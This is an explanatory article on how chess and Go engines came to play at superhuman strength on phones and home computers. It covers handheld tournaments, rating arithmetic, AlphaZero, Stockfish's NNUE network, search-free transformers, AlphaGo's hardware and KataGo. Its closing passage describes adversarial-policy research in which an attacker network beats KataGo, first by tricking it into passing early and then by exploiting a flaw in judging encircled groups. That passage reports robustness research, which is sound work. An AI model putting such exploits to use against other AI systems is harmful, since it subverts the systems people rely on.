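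Its main rival was HIARCS, an engine by the English programmer Mark Uniacke that ran on Palm handhelds. At tournament speed, HIARCS on a 144 MHz Palm drew 10–10 with ChessGenius 3 on a 90 MHz Pentium PC. A version of ChessGenius had knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994. HIARCS on the same Palm lost 13½–6½ to each of two newer programs on 450 MHz PCs. In January 2005 HIARCS beat the German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson, rated 2616, by 3–1 over the internet, but the match was only four games, with half an hour per side plus ten seconds a move.

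HIARCS's makers also estimated how strongly successive versions played on different Palms, using the scale of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF):

| Processor speed | HIARCS 9.5–9.7 | HIARCS 12.1 | HIARCS 13.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | 2389 | 2489 | 2559 |
| 144 MHz | 2416 | 2516 | 2586 |
| 312 MHz | 2546 | 2646 | 2726 |
| 400 MHz | 2586 | 2699 | 2779 |

On these figures, version 13.1 on a 144 MHz Palm played as well as version 9.5 on a 400 MHz one, which also had 16 times as much memory for its hash table. The ratings are less precise than they look. Three of the four devices gained exactly 100 points with version 12.1, and all four gained 70 or 80 with version 13.1. The makers probably applied a general estimate of the improvement instead of testing each version on each device.

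### The Copa Mercosur

The Copa Mercosur, an annual tournament in Buenos Aires, was one of the few events that still let a computer play against people. ChessBase's *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (2005) describes the program Shredder as a regular participant. Five of the ten humans who played in 2008 returned in 2009, and one of them, Andrés Rodríguez of Uruguay, had been the best human finisher in 2005. The results are therefore a reasonable, if rough, way to compare machines:

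| Year | Program | Machine | Result | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Shredder 9 | 3.5 GHz Pentium 4 PC | First by 1½ points | 2758 |
| 2007 | Pocket Fritz 3, before release | Pocket PC | 5½/10, fourth | not published |
| 2008 | Pocket Fritz 3 | 624 MHz Pocket PC | 8/10, first | 2691 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 | 528 MHz HTC phone | 9½/10, first | 2898 or 2938 |

Shredder won in 2005 even though it gave away a piece for nothing in the third round, which ChessBase attributed to a technical fault.

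Pocket Fritz 3 did poorly at its first attempt. In *Pocket Fritz 3 took home 4th place*, Uri Blass pointed out that the program had missed a mate in one. He thought a handheld program should already have been scoring at grandmaster level, since Fritz 3 had achieved an international master's result on a 90 MHz PC in 1994.

The version that returned in 2008 had a new engine, HIARCS 12, which pedrox (2008) noted with surprise in *Pocket Fritz 3*. This time it won six games and drew four. *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney* lists the opponents' ratings, which average 2451. A score of 80% adds 240 points to that average, which confirms the performance rating of 2691 that Williamson gave a year later in *Pocket Fritz 4*. That rating is also close to the makers' estimate of 2699 for HIARCS 12.1 on a 400 MHz Palm.

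In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running the HIARCS 13 engine on an HTC Touch HD phone, won nine games and drew one at a tournament. Stanislav Tsukrov, who wrote the program's interface and operated it at the tournament, said it searched under 20,000 positions per second. Deep Blue searched 200 million per second, at least 10,000 times as many. Each of Deep Blue's 480 chips was over a hundred times as fast as the phone.

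In three minutes the phone could examine at most 3.6 million positions. With an effective branching factor of 6, it would search 8.4 plies deep. To reach 12 plies, about as deep as Deep Blue's full search, the program needed a branching factor of about 3.5. The pruning methods that PC programs already used could reduce it that far.

### Did the phone really play at 2938?

ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) gives the performance rating as 2938, and the program's makers pointed out that this was higher than Kasparov's peak rating of 2851. Other accounts give 2898. The difference comes from how the phone's 95% score is converted into rating points. Its ten opponents had an average rating of 2427, according to the crosstable in HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*. The usual formula adds about 511 points to that average, giving 2938, while FIDE's table adds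 470, giving 2897, one point below 2898.

The table and the formula diverge noticeably only when one side wins almost every game. Near a perfect score, each half point also has a large effect:

| Score against the 2009 field | With FIDE's table | With the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8½/10 | 2723 | 2728 |
| 9/10 | 2793 | 2809 |
| 9½/10 | 2897 | 2938 |
| 10/10 | 3227 | no upper limit |

The phone came close to scoring 8½. ChessBase (2009) reported during the event that the phone had a lost position against Jorge Cori, a 14-year-old from Peru, who then made two mistakes in time trouble. A loss in that game would have lowered its performance rating by about 210 points on the formula. The same reports attributed the bad position to a weakness in how programs played when the players had castled on opposite sides. The programs tended to close lines on the side where they should have sacrificed pawns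 to open them.

Another way to judge the result is to ask how often players of different strengths would score at least 9½ against this field. Suppose a player never loses and wins just often enough to match the score that the formula predicts:

| True rating | Chance of 9½ or 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 2600 | 0.5% |
| 2700 | 9% |
| 2800 | 35% |
| 2851 (Kasparov's peak) | 51% |
| 2938 | 74% |

Allowing for some losses would raise the weaker players' chances, because they would need more wins to reach the same average score. Ten games are therefore enough to show that the phone played at the level of a strong grandmaster, but not enough to distinguish a player rated 2750 from one rated 2950. Only three of the opponents were grandmasters, and the highest rated of them, at 2522, was more than 300 points below Kasparov's peak.

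The makers of HIARCS estimated that version 13.1 was 70 to 80 points stronger than 12.1, but the performance rating rose by more than 200 points between 2008 and 2009, which suggests that luck played a part. Version 13.1 had an estimated rating of 2779 on a 400 MHz Palm, so about 2800 is a sensible guess for the phone. That would put it among the best players in the world, but not necessarily above all of them.

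The same engine was much stronger on a PC. SSDF (2020) rates HIARCS 13.1 at 3100 on a 2.4 GHz desktop, based on 868 games, with a margin of error of about 24 points. If the two ratings are comparable, the desktop version would score about 86% against the Palm version.

### Phone against desktop

Five years later, a phone beat a desktop program that was about as strong as the best humans. Silver arranged the match, described in *Komodo 8* (2014), after hearing two strong players, one a grandmaster, argue that chess engines had improved over the previous decade only because computers were faster. He ran Komodo 8, then at the top of a major rating list, on a 2013 LG phone. Its opponent was Deep Shredder 10, a leading program from 2006, running on a modern PC with a four-core Intel i7.

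Silver compared the hardware by timing Komodo's search of the starting position to 20 plies on each machine. The phone took about 50 times as long. He then chose three opening positions and had each engine play both sides, with 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds a move. The phone app could analyse but not play a match, so Silver entered Shredder's moves by hand and told Komodo when to reply. Komodo won four games and drew two.

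A score of 5–1 corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points. Deep Shredder 10 had a rating of 2770 on a slower machine with one core, so Silver assumed it would rate at least 2800 on the i7 and concluded that the phone played at well over 3000. Six games leave a wide margin of error. At 4–2, the lead would have been 120 points and the phone's rating about 2920, still above the highest rating any human had reached.

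One of Silver's readers objected that general benchmarks put phones only eight to ten times behind desktops. Another replied that only speed at chess mattered, and that his own phone took 41 times as long as his desktop to reach the same search depth. A third doubted that a program from 2006 could use a 2014 processor efficiently. This objection is fair because Silver had measured the 50-fold difference with Komodo, not Shredder. It weakens the match as evidence about software progress, but it matters less for comparing the phone with people, since that only requires Shredder to have been as strong as a world-class human.

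Two facts suggest it was. Silver gives the older Shredder 9 a rating of 2725 on the engine list, and the same program had a performance rating of 2758 against humans at the 2005 Copa Mercosur, so the engine scale seems to have roughly matched the human one at this level. Deep Fritz, from the same generation as Deep Shredder 10, had also beaten the reigning world champion on a 2006 computer, and the i7 was much newer.

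Stockfish was even stronger than Komodo on phones. Laskos (*Komodo and SF*) ran a tournament between six engines on an Android device at one second per move. Stockfish won with 85 points out of 100, ahead of Komodo 8 with 65½, and then beat Komodo 71–29 in a separate match. The match score corresponds to a lead of about 156 Elo points, based on far more games than Silver played. Engines may rank differently when they have more time.

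Phones therefore passed the best human players between 2009 and 2014, probably early in that range, because the 2009 phone was already close and both engines and phone processors kept improving. No phone played a world champion in a match that could settle the year.

### Stockfish on a current phone

Rubery (2024) wrote in the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess* that Stockfish or Komodo on a smartphone would easily beat Deep Blue. The 2014 match had already made this likely, and Stockfish has since become much stronger, partly through a small neural network designed to run on ordinary processors.

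The main rating lists test engines on desktop processors, so a phone's rating has to be estimated. Stockfish 18 has a rating of 3829 on one of the lists that Banks reports. Suppose a current phone were 50 times slower than the processor used for that list, the same handicap that Silver measured in 2014. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings of speed. One of Silver's readers mentioned tests in which a doubling was worth as little as 30 points at tournament speed, while Thompson's old rule was 100. The phone would then lose between about 170 and 560 points:

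3829 − 170 ≈ 3660

3829 − 560 ≈ 3270

Stockfish on a phone would therefore be rated very roughly 3300 to 3700 on the engine scale. A phone with a smaller handicap would be nearer the top of that range. Even 3300 is almost 500 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2804, far more than any plausible mismatch between the engine and human scales.

The phone can reach this level without matching Deep Blue's speed. If it searched, to take a round number, one million positions per second, it would be at least 50 times as fast as Pocket Fritz 4 but only a two-hundredth as fast as Deep Blue. The 2020 estimate by Stockfish's developers for version 11 implies that a phone 50 times slower than a four-core processor could match the human champion with a twentieth of the champion's thinking time.

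## How can a neural-network chess engine run on a phone processor?

A phone can run a neural-network chess engine if the network is small and can reuse most of its calculations from one position to the next. Stockfish has used a network of this kind, called NNUE, since 2020. In 2017, it had seemed likely that neural networks would make the strongest chess engines dependent on specialised chips again.

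### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match without losing a game. AlphaZero ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. They write that its network focused the search on the most promising moves.

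Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions in a statement printed in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. Both sides had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for spending extra time at critical moments. It ran far more search threads than anyone had properly tested, its hash table was too small for them, and the version was a year old. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop.

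Nakamura's description fits AlphaZero's training, which used thousands of TPUs, better than the single machine it played on. DeepMind answered most of Romstad's objections with a longer match, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018). In that match, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Stockfish used its settings from the final of a 2016 computer championship.

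| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's resources | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores, 32 GB hash table |
| AlphaZero's resources | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's search speed | 70 million positions per second | 60 million positions per second |
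| AlphaZero's search speed | 80,000 positions per second | 60,000 positions per second |
| AlphaZero's rating lead, from the score | 100 points | 52 points |

The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had expected. AlphaZero's lead roughly halved, but it still won clearly. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

The two programs could not use the same hardware, because Stockfish cannot run on TPUs and AlphaZero's network would be very slow without them or a graphics card. Silver and colleagues estimated that one of their TPUs ran a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card then on sale. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as long. If a tenth of the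 time is equivalent to a machine a tenth as fast, AlphaZero could have beaten Stockfish's 44 cores with less than half of one Titan V and four or five processor cores. A home PC could provide that much computing power, but a phone could not.

Romstad thought a program like AlphaZero might run on ordinary computers within a few years, but he expected training one to remain beyond hobbyists' means unless volunteers pooled their computers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that copied AlphaZero's method, was trained on volunteers' computers. Its engine runs on home graphics cards. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, it also runs on a processor alone, even on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, but much more slowly.

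In May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. With only 14 wins against seven losses, the margin could have been luck. Stockfish was also improving, though it still used a hand-written evaluation function. Its developers measured version 11 at 150 rating points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

### A network designed for ordinary processors

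NNUE came from shogi, or Japanese chess. In 2018 most strong shogi programs evaluated a position by adding up weights for groups of three pieces. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) explains that such a sum is quick to update after a move, but cannot directly represent an arrangement of pieces that helps in one situation and is wasted in another. A neural network can represent this, but most shogi programs that used one ran it on a graphics card, which is efficient only when it evaluates many positions together. Alpha-beta search is poorly suited to such batches because it uses each score to decide what to skip next.

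Nasu designed NNUE, a network that evaluates one position at a time on an ordinary processor. Its name is the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse.

Each input to the network is either 0 or 1 and represents one combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. For example, one input is 1 only when White has a king on g1 and a knight on f3. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) gives the number of inputs as 64 × 641 = 41,024. The king can stand on 64 squares. For each of those, there are 640 combinations of the ten other kinds of piece (five for each side) and 64 squares, plus one unused entry left over from shogi. The network has one list of these inputs for each player, based on that player's own king. Besides the kings, the board holds at most 30 pieces, so at most 30 inputs in each list are 1.

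The first layer converts each list into 256 numbers. Every input has its own column of 256 weights, and the layer adds the columns for all inputs that are 1, plus a fixed starting value. In the forum discussion *Don't understand NNUE*, the programmer H. G. Muller compared this layer to the piece-square tables of older programs, which give each piece a value for each square. NNUE in effect has 256 such tables for every position of the king.

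After a move, the program keeps the old sum and changes only what is different:

new sum = old sum − columns for inputs that became 0 + columns for inputs that became 1

An ordinary move changes two inputs in each list, one for the square the piece left and one for the square it reached. A capture changes a third. A king move takes more computation because the king's square is part of every input in that player's list, so the program has to add up all the columns for that player again. The other player's list does not include that king, so it changes only if the king captures a piece or castles, which also moves a rook.

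The two sets of 256 numbers then pass through three much smaller layers, with 32, 32 and one output, and the last output is the score. Before each of these layers, the network clips any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 127 to 127. The clipping lets the value of one piece depend on where the others are. Without it, the whole network would reduce to one large sum, like the older shogi evaluation.

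Clipping also keeps the numbers small enough for low-precision arithmetic. NNUE stores the first layer's weights as 16-bit integers and the later layers' weights as 8-bit integers. Modern processors have vector instructions, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once, and each instruction can process more numbers if they are smaller. A phone processor with 128-bit vector registers can add eight 16-bit numbers or multiply sixteen 8-bit numbers at a time. Using integers also prevents rounding errors from building up in the running sum, however many moves the program makes and takes back.

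Nasu found that the older shogi evaluation spent most of its time fetching weights from scattered places in memory. NNUE reads each column of weights in order, which leaves time for more arithmetic. He chose the network's size so that a program could search as many positions per second as before. His paper included no tests of playing strength.

### Counting the operations

Suppose White opens the game by moving a knight from g1 to f3, with all 30 pieces other than the kings still on the board. The program could calculate the first layer in three ways:

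| Method | Columns for each player | Operations for both players |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every input by its weights | 41,024 | 21,004,288 |
| Add only the columns for pieces on the board | 30 | 15,360 |
| Update the previous sum | 2 | 1,024 |

The update takes 1,024 operations (2 columns × 256 numbers × 2 players). That is a fifteenth of the work of adding up the pieces again, and about a twenty-thousandth of the work of a full multiplication.

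The later layers cannot use this method, because many of their inputs may change after every move. For each position they need

512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 1 = 17,440 multiplications

The whole network therefore takes 18,464 operations per position instead of about 21 million. Skipping inputs that are 0 cuts the total to 32,800, and updating the running sum cuts it to 18,464. The proportional saving in time may be larger or smaller than the saving in operations, because the processor handles more 8-bit numbers than 16-bit ones in each instruction.

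This design lets the network have many parameters without using most of them for each move. The first layer has 10.5 million weights, which take up about 21 megabytes, but the knight move involves only about one in 10,000 of them. The network's input leaves out some information, such as whether a king may still castle. cp4space points out that this does little harm, because Stockfish uses the network only to score positions at the end of a deep search.

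### What Stockfish gained

Stockfish's developers added NNUE to the engine in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of 93 rating points over the handwritten evaluation in 60,000 very short games on one thread, and 89 points in 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight threads, each with a margin of error of about two points. The developers said the gain depended somewhat on the hardware.

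The engine gained this strength even though, according to cp4space, its search slowed from about 100 million to 50 million positions per second. If a doubling of speed is worth 30 to 100 points, the range used above for phones, the new evaluation would have been worth roughly 120 to 190 points if the engine had still searched as many positions. According to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Stockfish 12, released that September, was about 130 points stronger than version 11. That figure also includes other improvements.

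A graphics card was unnecessary. The same network could run on a phone, with the same exchange of search speed for better judgement.

### Where the training positions came from

The network needs little computation during play because developers used a great deal of computation to train it beforehand. For the first networks, they had the old version of Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained the network to predict the resulting scores. The network therefore learned to estimate in one step what the old evaluation could find only by looking ahead.

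Each training position could require thousands of evaluations. According to cp4space, producing the data took orders of magnitude more computation than training the network on it. Once Stockfish's developers had a better network, they could use it to score new positions for training the next one.

Stockfish's developers also began to use Leela's much larger networks. Stockfish 14, released in 2021, was trained on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. By version 18 the number had passed 100 billion, and for version 19 they used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

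Leela evaluated about 40,000 positions per second in cp4space's comparison. At that speed, one machine would need about 29 days to evaluate 100 billion positions once each, or about 79 years if each score came from a search of 1,000 positions. The project does this computation once for each set of training data. Anyone who downloads the engine can then use a small network trained on Leela's evaluations, even on a phone that could never run Leela's own network quickly.

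### How the network has grown

The first layer has become much larger since 2020. In Stockfish 14 it had 45,056 inputs and 520 outputs for each player, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A later version of Stockfish's source file *nnue architecture* sets the number of outputs at 3,072. An ordinary move still involves two columns per player, so it then takes 12,288 additions or subtractions, 12 times as many as in 2020. But the next layer has only 15 outputs instead of 32, which limits the extra work in the part that the program must recalculate for every position.

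The developers have also changed what the network receives as input:

| Version | Year | Main changes to the evaluation | Gain in the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16.1 | 2024 | Handwritten evaluation removed; small second network added for easily decided positions | Up to 27 points over version 16 |
| Stockfish 18 | 2026 | New inputs for threatened pieces | Up to 46 points over version 17 |
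| Stockfish 19 | 2026 | Redundant threat inputs removed; inputs for pairs of pawns added; second network removed | Up to 44 points over version 18 |

Stockfish 19, the newest release, uses the 16th network design in the series. Its developers removed redundant inputs, which made the program file smaller. They also used quantization-aware training, which accounts for the rounding of weights to low-precision integers, so the network can lose less accuracy when it runs on an ordinary processor.

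The gains were measured in matches between versions of Stockfish and come partly from improvements to the search. Stockfish's developers consider version 18 stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. The estimate of 3300 to 3700 for a current phone supports this.

### Can a network play well without searching?

A larger network can replace the search almost entirely. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), DeepMind researchers trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish 16's score for each legal move. The largest, with 270 million parameters, plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the best, without looking at the opponent's replies.

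The training data came from ten million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish scored every legal move in 530 million positions from these games, giving about 15 billion scores. At about 0.05 seconds per score, this would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. The transformer learned to imitate these short searches well enough to reach a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

That rating is not comparable to Carlsen's 2804, since Lichess players form a separate pool. Blitz also favours a program that never searches, because more time would improve people's play but would not change the program's moves.

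The method removes the search, but each decision takes a lot of computation. If the transformer used each of its 270 million parameters only once per legal move, a position with 35 moves would take about 9.5 billion multiplications. The 2020 NNUE network could evaluate about 510,000 positions with the same number of operations. A phone searching one million positions per second, the round figure used earlier, would do that in about half a second. The transformer actually needs more multiplications than this, because it uses most of its parameters again for each symbol in the description of the position. Stored as 16-bit numbers, its parameters would take up 540 megabytes, compared with 21 megabytes for the 2020 network.

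Better training can improve such a network without making it larger. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same data and the same three transformer sizes, but spread each target score over a range of neighbouring values instead of assigning it to one. On 10,000 chess puzzles, this closed the gap to a version of AlphaZero that ran 400 rounds of search per move. However, puzzles have a single correct solution, and solving them only indirectly measures how well a program plays whole games.

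Leela's developers also moved to transformers. Their older networks, like AlphaZero's, were convolutional. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1. In a transformer, information can pass directly between any two squares. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that, without search, the project's BT4 transformer played nearly 300 rating points stronger than its best convolutional network, with fewer parameters and less computation.

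BT4 also solved more puzzles than DeepMind's best transformer, according to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). It chose each move in one pass through the network instead of evaluating every possible move separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4's play without search as grandmaster level, though the games it reports are a 5–0 win over one player rated above 2100.

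These networks can recognise some features that a search has difficulty finding. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely despite having less material. A search may look many moves ahead, find no way for the stronger side to make progress, and still score the position as winning for that side.

The computation needed for play without search is falling. *Chessformer*, a 2026 paper on the design used in BT4, reported leading strength without search using a twentieth of the parameters and computation, according to a summary by Jung (2026), in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*. The same saving would cut DeepMind's 9.5 billion multiplications per decision to about 475 million, equivalent to some 26,000 NNUE evaluations. Search still adds strength to these networks. Leela combines the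 new design with tree search, and adopting the design made the full engine more than 100 rating points stronger.

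## How did superhuman Go move from a cluster to one graphics card?

Alpha-beta search worked well for chess programs from Deep Blue to phone apps, but it never worked well in Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves in a typical position, against 35 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply in Go multiplies the work of an alpha-beta search by about 16. Searching 2.2 billion positions, enough to reach 12 plies in chess, would reach fewer than eight in Go.

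Scoring a position is also harder in Go. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether it will survive, which may take many moves to settle. The best programs therefore used Monte Carlo tree search and judged positions by playing semi-random games to the end. By 2015 Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on the online server KGS, a strong amateur rank, and the open-source Pachi had reached 2 dan. DeepMind ran each of them on a single machine with 8 to 32 processors in its tests. Many researchers thought a win against a professional without a handicap was at least ten years away.

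### How two networks steer the search

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few candidates. The value network estimates who will win from a position.

The developers trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games on KGS. On positions it had not seen, it chose the human expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. They then improved a copy of it through self-play. That copy beat Pachi in 85% of games without searching, while Pachi simulated 100,000 games per move. They trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. One pass through it evaluated a position nearly as accurately as playing many games to the end with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

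At each position *s* on the way down the tree, AlphaGo follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P*(*s*, *a*) is its probability from the policy network. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried the move, and *N*(*s*) counts its tries of all moves in that position. The constant *c*, which AlphaGo set at 5, controls how much the search explores. Suppose the search has tried three moves 100 times in total:

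| Move | Probability | Tries | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The search tries B next, although A has the better average so far. If the averages stay the same, it tries B four times before B's bonus shrinks enough for the search to switch to A. It doesn't choose C until it has made about 2,600 tries. Most of Go's 250 moves are like C, so the search uses almost no computation on them.

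AlphaGo's search scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. The playouts use a much simpler policy that chooses a move in two microseconds, while the policy network takes three milliseconds. In its 2015 match against the European champion, Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

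### Which machine did AlphaGo use?

DeepMind's papers describe four main versions. The ratings come from a later tournament at five seconds per move, reported by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

| Version | Best-known result | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, many machines | 3144 |
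| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs, many machines | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5185 |

Press reports often give AlphaGo 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. A presentation published by NVIDIA attributes the same figures to "earlier versions of AlphaGo". They belong to the largest configuration in a test of how AlphaGo's strength grew with hardware, and neither famous match used it. The 2016 paper gives these results for games at two seconds per move:

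| GPUs | CPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

AlphaGo's cluster added less playing strength than its size suggests. A single machine with eight GPUs was rated within 20 points of Fan Hui's 2908 and won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The largest configuration was rated only 28 points above the one that played Fan Hui and won 53% of the games between them, too small a lead to be sure it was stronger.

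### Faster chips or better networks?

Between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind replaced the GPUs with TPUs, enlarged both networks and trained the value network on better games. Together these changes raised AlphaGo's rating by about 600 Elo points, but the papers do not report how much each one contributed.

AlphaGo Master used four TPUs, a twelfth as many as AlphaGo Lee, and was rated 1,119 points higher. In the 2015 hardware test, going from 8 to 176 GPUs raised the rating by 250 points, or about 56 points per doubling. At that rate, cutting the hardware to a twelfth would have lowered an unchanged program's rating by about 200 points, so the new software added roughly 1,300 points. That estimate would be somewhat lower if Master's TPUs were a faster generation than Lee's.

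Most of that gain probably came from the networks. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games and gave each the same search and thinking time. A residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, was rated over 600 points higher than the older design. It was about three times as deep, so its advantage must have come from better judgement, not speed. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600 points. This saves computation because one pass does both jobs, but the developers thought the greater benefit was that learning both tasks gave the network more generally useful features.

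AlphaGo Master ran on one machine and still used random playouts, so dropping them was not what made that possible. Playouts had been essential in 2015, when the single-machine version was rated 2890 with playouts and the value network together, 2416 with playouts alone and 2177 with the value network alone. AlphaGo Zero used no playouts and was rated 327 points above Master, but it also learned without human games, so the gain cannot be credited to either change. Dropping playouts did make a home version simpler, because they ran on ordinary processors, at about 1,000 per second per thread, while a program without them runs almost entirely on the graphics card.

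AlphaGo Zero could probably have played at a superhuman level on one Titan V graphics card, which was about as fast as one of the four TPUs the program used. In the 2015 test, going from four GPUs to one lowered AlphaGo's rating by 669 points. The same drop would leave AlphaGo Zero at about 4500, far above the version that beat Lee Sedol. But DeepMind never released the program.

### KataGo at home

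KataGo, which anyone can download, brought superhuman Go to home computers. Its search is usually measured in visits, each of which normally evaluates one new position. With one visit, the program plays the move its network rates highest.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated the strength of KataGo's best network from mid-2022 on the scale of a website that rates professional players, where the top player had 3845 points. They assumed that ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. They then used results of games between programs to estimate KataGo's strength relative to ELF OpenGo.

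They also measured the network at 33.4 billion arithmetic operations per position, about a million times as many as Stockfish's 2020 network. The 40-block network has roughly 47 million weights and uses nearly all of them at each of the board's 361 points. Wang and colleagues report that ten million visits take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which means at most about 2,800 visits per second. The last two columns below show the time per move at a tenth of that speed, as a rough figure for a laptop, and at three visits per second, for a slow phone:

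| Visits per move | Estimated level | At 2,800 per second | At 280 per second | At 3 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2738, weak professional | under 0.01 s | under 0.01 s | 0.3 s |
| 8 | 3063, top 500 in the world | under 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 2.7 s |
| 128 | About where superhuman play begins | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 43 s |
| 512 | 4500, over 600 points above the top player | 0.2 s | 1.8 s | 171 s |

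Very short searches would take longer than this on a graphics card because they offer few positions to evaluate at once, but a good home PC still needs only a fraction of a second to outplay any professional. A phone would have to sustain 100 billion operations per second to make three visits per second. At that speed, 75 moves with 128 visits each would take 54 minutes, well within the two hours each player had in the match with Lee Sedol. The weights would take up about 94 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. A phone can therefore very probably play superhuman Go, though this conclusion comes from calculations, not a match.

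KataGo has also become stronger for a given amount of computation. Wang and colleagues rate a 15-block network, comparable to the best one from 2019, at about 3560 with 1,600 visits. The 2022 network with 512 visits needs 50% more computation but is rated about 940 points higher. By the end of 2023, KataGo's developers had an 18-block design that took about as much computation to run as the 40-block one and beat both it and a 60-block network given equal computation.

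All these ratings assume that a program that beats stronger players will also beat weaker ones. In Go, that is not always true.

### The weak spot in KataGo

In 2019 the trading firm Jane Street, which hosted the KataGo project, wrote that otherwise superhuman programs had known weaknesses in large-scale fights and unusual shapes. One example was a problem from a 1713 Japanese collection that no earlier program could analyze well. KataGo could after a week of extra training, mostly on positions from that problem, but its developers were still looking for a more general fix.

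Wang and colleagues tried to find such weaknesses automatically. They trained a small network, the attacker, only on its own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could learn to beat this one opponent without learning to play Go well.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which lost the game under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

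A second attacker exploits a more serious flaw. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, which an amateur would see, but it typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before it loses the whole ring. The attacker, which still loses to human amateurs, won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million.

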